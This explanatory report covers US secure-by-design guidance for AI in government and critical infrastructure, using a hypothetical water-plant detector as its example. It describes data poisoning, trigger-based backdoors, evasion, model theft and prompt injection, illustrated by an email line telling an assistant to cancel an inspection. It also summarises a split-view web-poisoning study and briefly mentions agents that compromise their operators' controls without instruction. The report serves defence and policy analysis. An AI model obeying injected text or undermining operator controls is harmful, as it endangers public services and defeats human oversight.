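# Secure-by-design guidance for AI systems in US government and critical infrastructure

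## What secure by design means for an AI system

Secure by design means that the maker of a technology product builds security in from the start and does most of the work of keeping the product secure, instead of leaving that work to the customer. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, set out the approach for software in general in April 2023 and extended it to artificial intelligence the same year. Since then, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and their partners abroad have published guides on building, buying and running AI systems that resist tampering and attack. Much of that guidance concerns critical infrastructure, which includes services such as power, water, transport and finance whose failure would seriously harm the country.

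A hypothetical water plant has a few hundred sensors that measure chlorine, pressure and flow. Sensors foul, drift and sometimes freeze at one value, and an operator who trusts a bad chlorine reading may add the wrong dose to the supply. So the plant buys a model that flags readings that look faulty.

### The parts of the system and the stages of its life

The model is a mathematical function, $f$, whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, written $\theta$. The vendor starts with an archive of past readings, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and a technician's label for each, $y_i$: faulty or sound. Training is a search for the weights that make the total error on the archive as small as possible:

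$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the model's answer is from the technician's. If the archive supports a rule such as "flag any chlorine reading that has not changed for an hour", the weights come to encode something close to it, even though nobody writes the rule.

An AI system is the trained model plus the data, software, hardware and connections it needs to work. At the plant, that means the archive, the weights, the program that cleans the readings and feeds them in, the server, and the network links to the sensors and the operator's screen. An attacker can target any of these.

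The system's life has four stages. In design, the vendor decides whether a learned model suits the job, which data to use and what should happen when the model is wrong. Training sets the weights. Deployment connects the model to live sensors. In operation, staff monitor and update the system. They usually have to retrain it periodically because, as pumps age, the readings diverge from those in the archive (data drift). Retraining matters for security because it repeats the training stage while the plant is running.

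### CISA's principles

CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies abroad laid out the general approach in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which they revised in October 2023. They objected that software makers ship flawed products, find the flaws after customers have installed them, and leave the customers to apply the fixes at their own expense. When the first edition came out, CISA quoted the National Cybersecurity Strategy's similar complaint that end users bear too much of the burden.

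The agencies call a product secure by design if its maker has built it to reasonably protect devices, data and connected infrastructure from intruders. They ask makers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, to be radically open and accountable about flaws, and to ensure that senior executives back security. A related idea, secure by default, means the product is safe out of the box at no extra charge. The agencies compare this to seatbelts, which come with every new car.

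The main argument for moving the burden to the maker is scale. Many makers publish a hardening guide, a list of settings the customer should change to secure the product. Millions of customers then have to find, understand and apply the guide, and a small water utility may have nobody who can. A maker who ships the safe settings does the job for everybody. The plant would then receive a detector with remote access off and no default password, rather than an unsecured one with a long manual.

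The agencies concede that development may cost more and that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities. Their approach relies on a pattern in ordinary software, where a small number of root causes accounts for a large share of the flaws. A maker who removes a root cause, for instance by moving to a programming language that prevents a family of memory errors, eliminates the entire class of flaws. The agencies criticize makers who patch such flaws one at a time.

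### AI as software, and where the comparison breaks

The October 2023 revision explicitly covers makers of AI systems and models. The agencies wrote that some practices may need adapting, but that the three principles apply to all AI. CISA officials Lai and Spring made the case more fully in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argued that an AI system is software that does elaborate data processing, and that AI engineers have been skipping routine precautions. They wanted programs that load model files to guard against malicious code in those files, AI flaws to get public catalog numbers as other software flaws do, and software inventories to list models and their data.

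Their most practical point is that an attacker who wants to keep the plant's detector silent can break into the server through a known vulnerability and change the output, which works just as well as attacking the model itself. Weaknesses specific to AI therefore matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

Some field evidence supports this, but it is thin. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalog of attacks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had doctored to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical methods that dominate the research literature. But the study covered only one product, and its sample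 would have missed more sophisticated attacks that made the detector misclassify a page with high confidence.

Flaws in an AI model are harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software, where a programmer can find the faulty line and rewrite it. If the plant's detector misses a chlorine sensor that fails slowly, the code that runs the model is still correct, since it does little more than multiply and add. The flaw lies in the weights taken together, not in any single weight. The vendor can retrain the model on more examples of slow failure, but cannot locate the original flaw or prove that the new weights have not introduced another. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted by Tech Monitor, attributed this difficulty to the model's internal logic relying on data, which often makes it hard or impossible to say why the model does what it does.

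Lai and Spring accept part of this. They wrote that inputs that force a model into error differ in practice from the malformed inputs that programmers already know how to reject. A chlorine value chosen to cause the detector to make an error is still a valid number, so it will pass a format check.

Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and some theoretical results show limits on what common defenses can achieve. Most defenses are used because they seem to work, and stronger attacks have broken many of them; one team got around 13 published defenses in a single project. Secure by design assumes that makers can remove whole classes of flaws, as they can with some memory errors by changing programming languages, but nobody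 knows how to do this for the weaknesses a model learns. Makers are still responsible for outcomes, and they can still be open about known failures and engineer carefully around the model so that a wrong answer does limited damage.

### The attacks, by what the attacker must control

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by features including the attacker's goal, the stage of the system's life cycle, and what the attacker controls. The last is the most useful to a defender, because the plant can try to deny the attacker each kind of control.

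In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ in the formula above, and alters or adds examples so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Controlling the labels helps but is not essential. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case very close to the water plant. Operators often retrain attack detectors for industrial control systems on data from the running plant to keep up with drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that a real attack later goes unnoticed. A supplier or intruder with access to the model can change $\theta$ directly, which NIST calls model poisoning.

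A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. The attacker usually needs control of both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the later input, to present it. If a company has outsourced its training, the attacker may instead plant the backdoor through the source code. At the plant, the trigger might be a faint ripple in a pressure signal that the model has learned to classify as "all sound". Ordinary accuracy tests are likely to miss the backdoor because the test data don't contain the ripple. Inspecting the training data may not reveal it either, because, according to one result in NIST's survey, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack.

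An attacker using adversarial examples needs no access to training and controls only the input at the time of use. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ wrong, which NIST calls evasion. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate such a $\delta$. One who can only submit inputs and see the answers can search for it, typically in fewer than 1,000 tries with recent methods. Most of this research concerns images, where almost any pixel can change a little. Sensor data are probably harder to forge, since flow, pressure and chlorine readings have to stay consistent with one another. Researchers working on network traffic found that methods from image research often produced inputs that could not occur in practice.

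Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model, and many require only the ability to send queries. The attacker may learn whether a certain record was in the training data, reconstruct some of that data, or build a working copy of the model. For a water utility, the copy is probably the bigger worry, because an attacker can practice evasion on it in private, and inputs that fool one model often fool another. Lai and Spring concluded that even a risk-neutral security policy, one with no extra caution built in, would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data.

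Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which take in instructions and information as the same kind of text. An attacker who controls some of the text a model reads can get the model to treat it as an instruction. Suppose the plant adds an assistant that reads maintenance emails and drafts work orders. If a supplier's email contains a line saying to cancel an inspection, the assistant could follow it. NIST separates direct attacks, which come through the prompt, from indirect ones, which arrive in a document or web page. An attacker doesn't need to log in to carry out an indirect attack.

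### The agencies and their roles

CISA advises infrastructure owners, and its *Artificial Intelligence* page describes it as National Coordinator for critical infrastructure security and resilience. Its capacity has shrunk. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October, in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, that the agency was rebuilding after staffing cuts and had given itself a year to review its capabilities.

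The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and also protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center worked with CISA and others on the 2024 guidance for organizations that run AI systems built elsewhere. The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026). The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which buys and uses a great deal of AI and decides which systems may run on its networks.

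NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes standards and terminology. Its guidance is voluntary. Within NIST, CAISI handles AI standards and model testing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and sets their shared policy, including on AI. The director, Jay Clayton, also leads the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

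The new names come from the White House's executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in documents other than statutes. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so legal definitions don't change and old regulations and contracts don't need to be rewritten. In December, Giella still found both terms on agency websites.

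### The joint guidelines of November 2023

The first guide in the AI series is NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, released on November 26, 2023. CISA (2023) counted 23 organizations that backed the guidelines, and companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to them. Two days later, WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing center, passed them on to utilities in *CISA and UK NCSC Unveil Joint Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023).

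The agencies divided their advice into design, development (including training), deployment, and operation and maintenance. During design, a provider should work out what would happen if the model misbehaved and limit the actions it can trigger, using non-AI fail-safes where necessary. During development, the provider should vet its suppliers and keep records of its data, models and prompts. Before release, it should test the system's security and publish digital fingerprints of the model files so customers can detect alterations. Once the system is running, the provider should monitor inputs and outputs, and treat a major change to the data, model or prompts as a new version of the product.

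NCSC and CISA follow the 2023 principles closely on responsibility. Users rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks of an AI component, so the provider should be responsible for security further down the supply chain. The agencies want AI security risks treated as critical if a breach could cause physical damage, for example at a water plant.

There is an exception for risks the provider cannot mitigate, which it should disclose to users along with advice on safe use. In ordinary software this exception might cover only a few risks, but in AI it covers many, because providers cannot reliably remove learned weaknesses. A water plant may therefore receive a well-built product with a list of ways it can be fooled, leaving the operator with some of the security burden that secure by design was meant to remove.

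The guidelines are recommendations that vendors don't have to follow. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025) reported that critics had seen CISA's wider secure-by-design effort as a "pinky promise" from technology companies instead of regulation, but the White House adopted the term "secure by design" in its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

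## What the 2025 AI Action Plan asked for and which rules bind

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Most of the plan is about building AI faster and selling more of it abroad. It covers the security of AI systems in about a page and a half, at the end of the part on infrastructure. The government's web page for the plan lists the three security headings alongside the power grid and chip factories.

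### Three passages and eight requests

The AI Action Plan's section on critical infrastructure says that AI helps attackers as well as defenders. The White House wants infrastructure owners, many of whom have little money, to adopt AI tools for defense, and it acknowledges that the tools themselves will be exposed to attack. The plan says every use of AI in safety-critical or homeland security applications "should entail the use of ..." that can detect shifts in their own performance and warn of possible data poisoning or adversarial examples.

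The plan's section on secure-by-design AI concerns the government's own systems, especially those for national security. The White House said the government has a responsibility to protect these systems against malicious inputs, and gave data poisoning and privacy attacks as examples of inputs that put a system's performance at risk. This is imprecise, because an attacker who works out whether a certain record was in the training data does harm without making the model perform any worse.

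The White House asked for incident response planning that limits the damage to critical services when an AI system fails. It also wanted existing response procedures in government and industry to cover AI.

The three passages contain eight recommended actions:

| Recommended action | Lead | Others involved |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) for infrastructure sectors | DHS | CAISI, National Cyber Director |
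| Issue and maintain guidance for private companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | DHS | None named |
| Pass known AI vulnerabilities from federal agencies to the private sector | None named | None named |
| Refine the Pentagon's frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits for responsible and generative AI | Defense Department | NIST, Director of National Intelligence |
| Publish an intelligence community standard on AI assurance | Director of National Intelligence | Defense Department, CAISI |
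| Bring AI into the standards, practices and equipment of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | AI and cybersecurity companies |
| Add AI to CISA's incident and vulnerability response playbooks | None named | None named |
| Encourage responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information under an existing executive order | Defense Department, DHS, Director of National Intelligence | Several White House offices |

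None of the eight actions has a deadline. Both actions under the secure-by-design heading are assigned to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* presents them as the way to promote secure-by-design AI across the government. None of the eight calls for commercial makers to change their products, although CISA and its partners wrote their 2023 principles for makers.

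The sentence on safety-critical AI is the most demanding in the three passages, but the White House didn't explain there what makes an AI system secure by design, which applications count as safety-critical, or who should check compliance. Readers have supplied their own meanings. *AI in the Cyber Trenches*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, lists embedded safeguards, resilience standards and a minimal attack surface. CyberScoop reported a call for industry to adopt secure-by-design standards, but the White House named none in the three passages.

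"Detect performance shifts" sounds more precise, but it leaves open how large a shift and how soon. Suppose technicians at the water plant recheck 100 of the detector's answers each month, and the detector is normally right 95% of the time. The monthly number of errors then averages 5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 2.2$$

If the plant sounds an alert at ten or more errors, it will get a false alert in about 3% of months, or roughly once every three years. If accuracy falls to 90%, the alert has only about a 55% chance of going off in the first month. A lower threshold would catch the drop sooner but produce more false alerts. Either setting would arguably satisfy the White House's sentence. A backdoor that activates only when its trigger appears would leave the error count unchanged, so even a good performance monitor could miss the poisoning.

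### The plan's legal force

The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), described the plan's contents as "nonbinding policy goals". Executive orders can bind agencies, and President Trump signed three to accompany the plan. They dealt with data center permits, exports of American AI, and "woke" AI, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. None was about protecting AI systems from attack. For infrastructure operators, the government planned to expand information sharing, risk evaluations and guidance, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

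In the AI Action Plan, the White House chose to ask for a binding rule on biosecurity but not on AI security. It wanted federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and it asked for "enforcement mechanisms for this requirement rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

An agency that wants to act on the plan has to use its own powers, and this takes time. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. In November, more than fifteen months after the White House asked for standards, it announced the resulting report on what those standards should cover. The announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), cited the plan as the motive and listed updates to NIST's incident response guidelines as future work.

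### How advice becomes a duty

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. Its main examples are memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. Agencies have to follow these memos, but companies and cities don't unless a contract passes a requirement on to them.

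OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, is the memo closest to the plan's sentence on safety-critical AI and came out three months before the plan. In it, Director Russell Vought required extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, people's rights, their health and safety, or critical infrastructure. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is used this way in the safety-critical functions of infrastructure.

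Before deploying a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must look for gaps, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor for unforeseen circumstances and for changes to the system, its data or its setting. This monitoring requirement is the closest binding counterpart to the White House's line about performance shifts. Agencies must also train operators, keep humans in charge, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. They had until April 3, 2026 to document all this, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

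The requirements are binding, but how much they cover depends heavily on agencies' own decisions. An agency can exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration if its chief AI officer certifies it. That officer can also waive a requirement in writing when complying would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. An agency can also decide that a system isn't high-impact. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes hiring and pre-employment screening. However, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category.

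OMB's M-25-21 is also only partly a security rule. It lists adversarial manipulation as a source of risk but leaves the security of training data and inputs to other federal policies. It excludes AI used as a component of a national security system and exempts the intelligence agencies from its requirements for high-impact AI.

Most binding security requirements for federal systems come through Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalog of controls, which are specific safeguards such as keeping logs or restricting access. Private companies can choose whether to follow NIST's guidance, but the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and the standards under it require agencies to select controls from the catalog for their ordinary systems. A senior official then decides whether to grant each system an authorization to operate. Cloud services go through FedRAMP, a government-wide program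 that assesses them against requirements drawn largely from the same catalog, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment.

Contracts extend these duties to suppliers. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion memo on buying AI, sets out what agencies should put in those contracts. According to the National Law Review, contracts must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system's performance and risks, and must comply with the high-impact practices where those apply. OMB encourages, but does not require, agencies to make vendors carry out their own regular assessments.

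Private infrastructure falls under sector rules, which vary a lot. Operators of the high-voltage power grid can be fined for violating mandatory cybersecurity standards, while water utilities have much lighter duties.

### NIST's unfinished AI controls

The existing catalog covers AI systems because they run on computers, but most of it was written for ordinary software. NIST is trying to address AI more specifically with control overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with supplementary guidance, that results from tailoring a general baseline. For example, a general control might require an agency to detect unauthorized changes to its software, and an overlay could specify that this includes changes to the model weights.

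In its August 2025 concept paper, NIST planned overlays for five situations: using a generative assistant, using a predictive model such as the water plant's detector, running one AI agent, running several together, and developing AI. NIST hoped to issue its first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead released *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline of the predictive overlay and of an overview document, for discussion at a workshop.

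In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, gave new dates. She expected the predictive draft in the summer, the agent draft by early fall, and final versions by 2027 (Washington Technology, *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*, 2026). On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project. Its page, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest overlay text.

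The Cyber AI Profile, a related project for a wider audience, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary guide that many companies already use to organize their security work. The project covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defenses that use AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues produced a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025. Comments closed on January 30, 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. Pillitteri expected the next version in the summer, but in mid-November the project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

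Neither project currently binds anyone. Once NIST finishes an overlay, an agency could make it part of a system's required controls or write it into a contract. Other organizations can use as much or as little of it as they like. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), warned that regulators, agencies and plaintiffs might come to treat the profile as the benchmark for reasonable care by companies.

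### The end of mandatory attestation

For a while, a general rule also required the government's software suppliers to attest that they had followed secure development practices. OMB introduced it in response to the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders got into several federal agencies by hiding malicious code in an update to a widely used network management product. Suppliers used a standard form that CISA developed. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains that the form was meant to give the government one consistent way to evaluate its software supply chain.

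OMB ended the requirement on January 23, 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop their own policies for ensuring that products are secure. They may keep using the form, and they may write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

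Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) described this as a move away from a single approach for all agencies. An AI company that sells to a dozen agencies could get a different questionnaire from each, or none from some. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster expected more uncertainty for suppliers, although the reform was intended to reduce their burden.

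### A water utility, a chatbot and a defense contractor

Suppose a city owns the water plant and buys its detector from a commercial vendor. If the plant serves more than 3,300 people, America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires it to assess the risks to its system, including its computers and automated equipment, and to prepare an emergency response plan. It must review both every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done so. The assessment should cover the detector, but the law sets no security standard for it, and the utility sends the EPA only the certification, not the assessment. Some states, including New Jersey, add their own cybersecurity rules.

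The rest of the federal guidance is advice to the city, including the 2023 joint guidelines, the future NIST overlay and the White House's sentence on safety-critical AI. The city can make some of it binding on the vendor through the purchase contract, for example by requiring safe default settings, digital fingerprints for the model files and notice before any retraining. A small utility may lack the staff to write such terms or the bargaining power to get them. If the National Park Service used the same detector in a park's water system and relied on it for safety-critical decisions, OMB's high-impact requirements would presumptively apply.

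In March 2023 the EPA tried to go further by telling states to examine cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, water industry associations joined them, and a federal appeals court put the policy on hold. The EPA withdrew it that October.

A civilian agency that wants to buy a chatbot to answer the public's questions about a benefit must first decide whether the chatbot is high-impact. If it only points people to the right web page, it probably isn't. If officials will rely on its answers to decide who remains eligible, OMB presumes it is, and an official who disagrees must give the chief AI officer written reasons. If the chatbot is high-impact, the agency must test it, even if the vendor won't disclose the model. OMB suggests sending it queries and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.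 The agency also needs the impact assessment, the independent review, the signature and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal a harmful decision.

Some duties apply whether or not the chatbot is high-impact. The system needs an authorization to operate, usually with a FedRAMP assessment if the vendor runs it in the cloud, and the contract must give the agency the right to monitor it. OMB encourages the agency to document where the training data came from but doesn't require it. The attestation form has been optional since January 2026. Neither of OMB's AI memos specifically requires a test for prompt injection, which is probably the most obvious way to attack a chatbot. A careful agency would include one in its pre-deployment testing, but an agency could complete its paperwork without it.

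The third organization is a defense contractor that hosts a language model on its own servers so its engineers can ask it questions about controlled technical drawings. Its duties depend mainly on the data. A standard Defense Department contract clause has long required contractors that hold such information to apply a NIST list of 110 security requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Since November 2025, the department has also been phasing in a certification program to check that they comply. If the contractor runs the model on the department's behalf as a government system, it also needs an authorization to operate. Further rules apply to classified work.

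These requirements restrict access to the server, log its use and protect the drawings. They don't require the contractor to look for backdoors in the model or to test it with adversarial inputs. It is also less clear how the contractor should treat the weights after training the model further on the drawings. OMB warned civilian agencies that a model may reveal sensitive details of its training data, which suggests guarding the weights as closely as the drawings. In June 2026 the president directed national security agencies to protect the most advanced models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. Such a directive applies to the agencies, so it would normally reach the contractor through new contract terms.

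### The dispute over voluntary guidance

Vought, the most prominent official favoring flexibility, argued in a two-page memo in January that no single method of securing software works for every agency, and that the attestation rule had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs. The memo gives no compliance costs and no example of an agency being diverted, so on its own it's weak evidence.

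NIST's schedule is better evidence for his side. The first overlay draft was due in late 2025, but in October 2026 the project page still offered only an outline. If OMB had ordered agencies to follow the overlays from the start, they would have spent a year waiting for the text. Pillitteri said that the administration's priority is speed and acknowledged that NIST's standards can't keep pace with AI. According to NIST, participants in the January workshop raised a similar concern about whether the profile would remain stable. OMB's own rules have also changed quickly, with M-25-21 replacing a memo that was barely a year old.

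This argument is strongest for rules about the model itself, where attacks and defenses change quickly. It is weaker for access controls, logging and fixing known flaws quickly. These have been standard advice for decades and, as Lai and Spring pointed out, they protect AI systems too. Pillitteri herself described the coming guidance as an addition to existing security practice, "not a rip and replace". A binding rule limited to those basics probably wouldn't become outdated much faster than the rules agencies already follow.

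Those who want firmer rules start with the vendor's incentives. Suppose a safeguard costs a vendor $100,000 and lowers the chance of a serious breach by one percentage point. A breach would cost the vendor's customers $50 million and the vendor $2 million in lost business. The safeguard then saves the customers $500,000 on average and the vendor only $20,000. It is clearly worth having, but the vendor loses $80,000 by adding it, unless customers can recognize the safer product and will pay more for it. CISA and its partners made a similar complaint in 2023.

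SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* argues against Vought's decision and calls it odd that OMB abolished the requirement while still endorsing the form. It recommends a CISA guide that helps government buyers demand secure products, which would give vendors a commercial reason to comply. SolarWinds, the critics' best-known example, shows how much harm one insecure supplier can do. It doesn't show that a signed form would have prevented the attack, because a supplier can sign in good faith and still have an intruder in its build system.

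The White House's position on synthetic DNA may be stronger evidence for the critics, because the administration itself judged that voluntary attestation wasn't enough there. Securing an AI model is a less well-defined task than screening DNA, but the incentive problem is similar, and the White House didn't explain why voluntary measures should work better for AI in a water plant.

So far the government has used only voluntary measures, even for the most capable systems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It covers incidents in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's controls. All ten of its practices are voluntary, including notifying the government.

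## Securing the data used to train and run a model

The main US guidance on AI data is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a 22-page information sheet released on May 22, 2025, two months before the AI Action Plan. The agency's AI Security Center wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK, mainly for organizations that use AI in their daily work. In its announcement, NSA (2025) stressed the sheet's relevance to the Defense Department, defense contractors and national security systems. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) also encouraged civilian agencies and infrastructure operators to review it.

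The agencies discuss data from outside suppliers, maliciously modified data and data drift. An operator that buys a finished model never sees most of its training data, so much of the work of securing it falls to the vendor. But an operator such as a water plant holds the sensor readings used for retraining, and NSA wants new data to get the same protection as the original training data.

### The ten practices

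The table lists the ten practices roughly in the order a team would carry them out, which differs from the agencies' numbering.

| Practice | What the organization does | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | Uses a standard framework to find where data is exposed, and repeats the exercise | Nothing directly, but it reveals gaps in the other nine |
| Classify data and control access | Sorts data by sensitivity and limits who can read or change it | Theft and tampering by people without access |
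| Choose reliable sources and track provenance | Prefers authoritative sources and logs each item's origin and path | Some poisoning at the source |
| Verify integrity | Compares cryptographic hashes after storage or transfer | Changes made after someone recorded the hash |
| Sign data | Signs the original and every revision | Forged data and anonymous changes |
| Use trusted infrastructure | Processes data in isolated, secure environments | Tampering during processing |
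| Encrypt data | Encrypts it in storage, in transit and during processing | Theft and eavesdropping |
| Store data securely | Uses devices that meet federal cryptographic standards | Theft from storage |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Masks personal details, adds measured noise, or trains at several sites without pooling the data | Some privacy attacks on the finished model |
| Delete data securely | Erases drives before reuse or disposal | Recovery of old data |

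Encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques and secure deletion mainly keep data secret and do little against poisoning. For example, a contractor with permission to label the plant's readings can send false labels over an encrypted connection. Of the ten practices, only choosing reliable sources deals directly with data that is already bad when it arrives, and the agencies ask for authoritative sources only "to the extent possible".

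### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one chlorine reading in the plant's archive from 0.8 to 0.9 would change about half the bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The vendor can therefore compute the hash $h = H(x)$ when it collects the archive $x$, and hash the file on its disk, $x'$, before each training run. If $H(x') \neq h$, the file has changed. The check takes little compute, and the vendor doesn't need to know what kind of change to look for.

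An intruder who can alter the archive may also be able to replace the recorded hash. Digital signatures make such a replacement detectable. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. NSA wants the original data signed and each later revision signed by the person who made it, with methods designed to resist quantum computers. The protection fails if someone steals the secret key or if the rightful signer signs bad data.

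A provenance record lists where each item came from and what people or programs did to it afterward. NSA recommends an append-only record, in which users can add entries but not rewrite old ones. One common way to make rewriting detectable is to build each entry's hash from the entry itself, $e_k$, and the previous hash:

$$h_k = H(e_k \,\|\, h_{k-1})$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining the two strings. Altering an old entry changes every hash after it, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. NSA wants lasting changes to the data, such as a cropped image, stored as new entries. It also wants developers to check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database.

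These checks show whether data has changed since somebody vouched for it, but not whether it was good in the first place. Suppose the plant's contractor marks 300 examples of slow chlorine-sensor failure as "sound" before delivering the archive. The vendor hashes and signs the file on arrival, and every later check passes because the file is unchanged. The checks will also miss false sensor signals that an intruder feeds in during retraining, because the plant will record and sign those signals as received.

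A provenance record is more useful than a hash here, but only after someone suspects a problem. If an engineer finds one bad label, the vendor can use the record to identify the contractor and pull everything else that contractor worked on.

### Two ways to poison web data

By 2023, researchers had written hundreds of papers on what an attacker could do with poisoned training data, but most assumed that the attacker could get it into the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to get it in and worked out what they would cost. The 2025 sheet takes both attacks and most of its defenses against them from this study.

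The first attack, split-view poisoning, exploits the way many image datasets are distributed. To avoid storage costs and copyright trouble, the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the domains on the list later expire, and anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the old address. Users who then download from that address get a picture the maintainer never saw.

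LAION-400M is a list of links to about 400 million images. At 2023 prices, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of those images, or roughly 40,000, by spending $60 on expired domains. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate experiment, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy, and the resulting model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

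Hashes work well against this attack. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image, and the user's download program discards anything that doesn't match. But websites also resize and re-encode images for legitimate reasons, and the check rejects those images too. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded more than 60% of the surviving images. Some hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to fool them.

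The maintainer also has to compute the hash before an attacker replaces the data. COYO-700M, another dataset in the study, took nearly a year to collect. On the day of its release, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images. If the maintainer had computed the hashes that day, any images the attacker had already replaced would have passed the check.

Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets included hashes, but nearly all the third-party download programs ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added image hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

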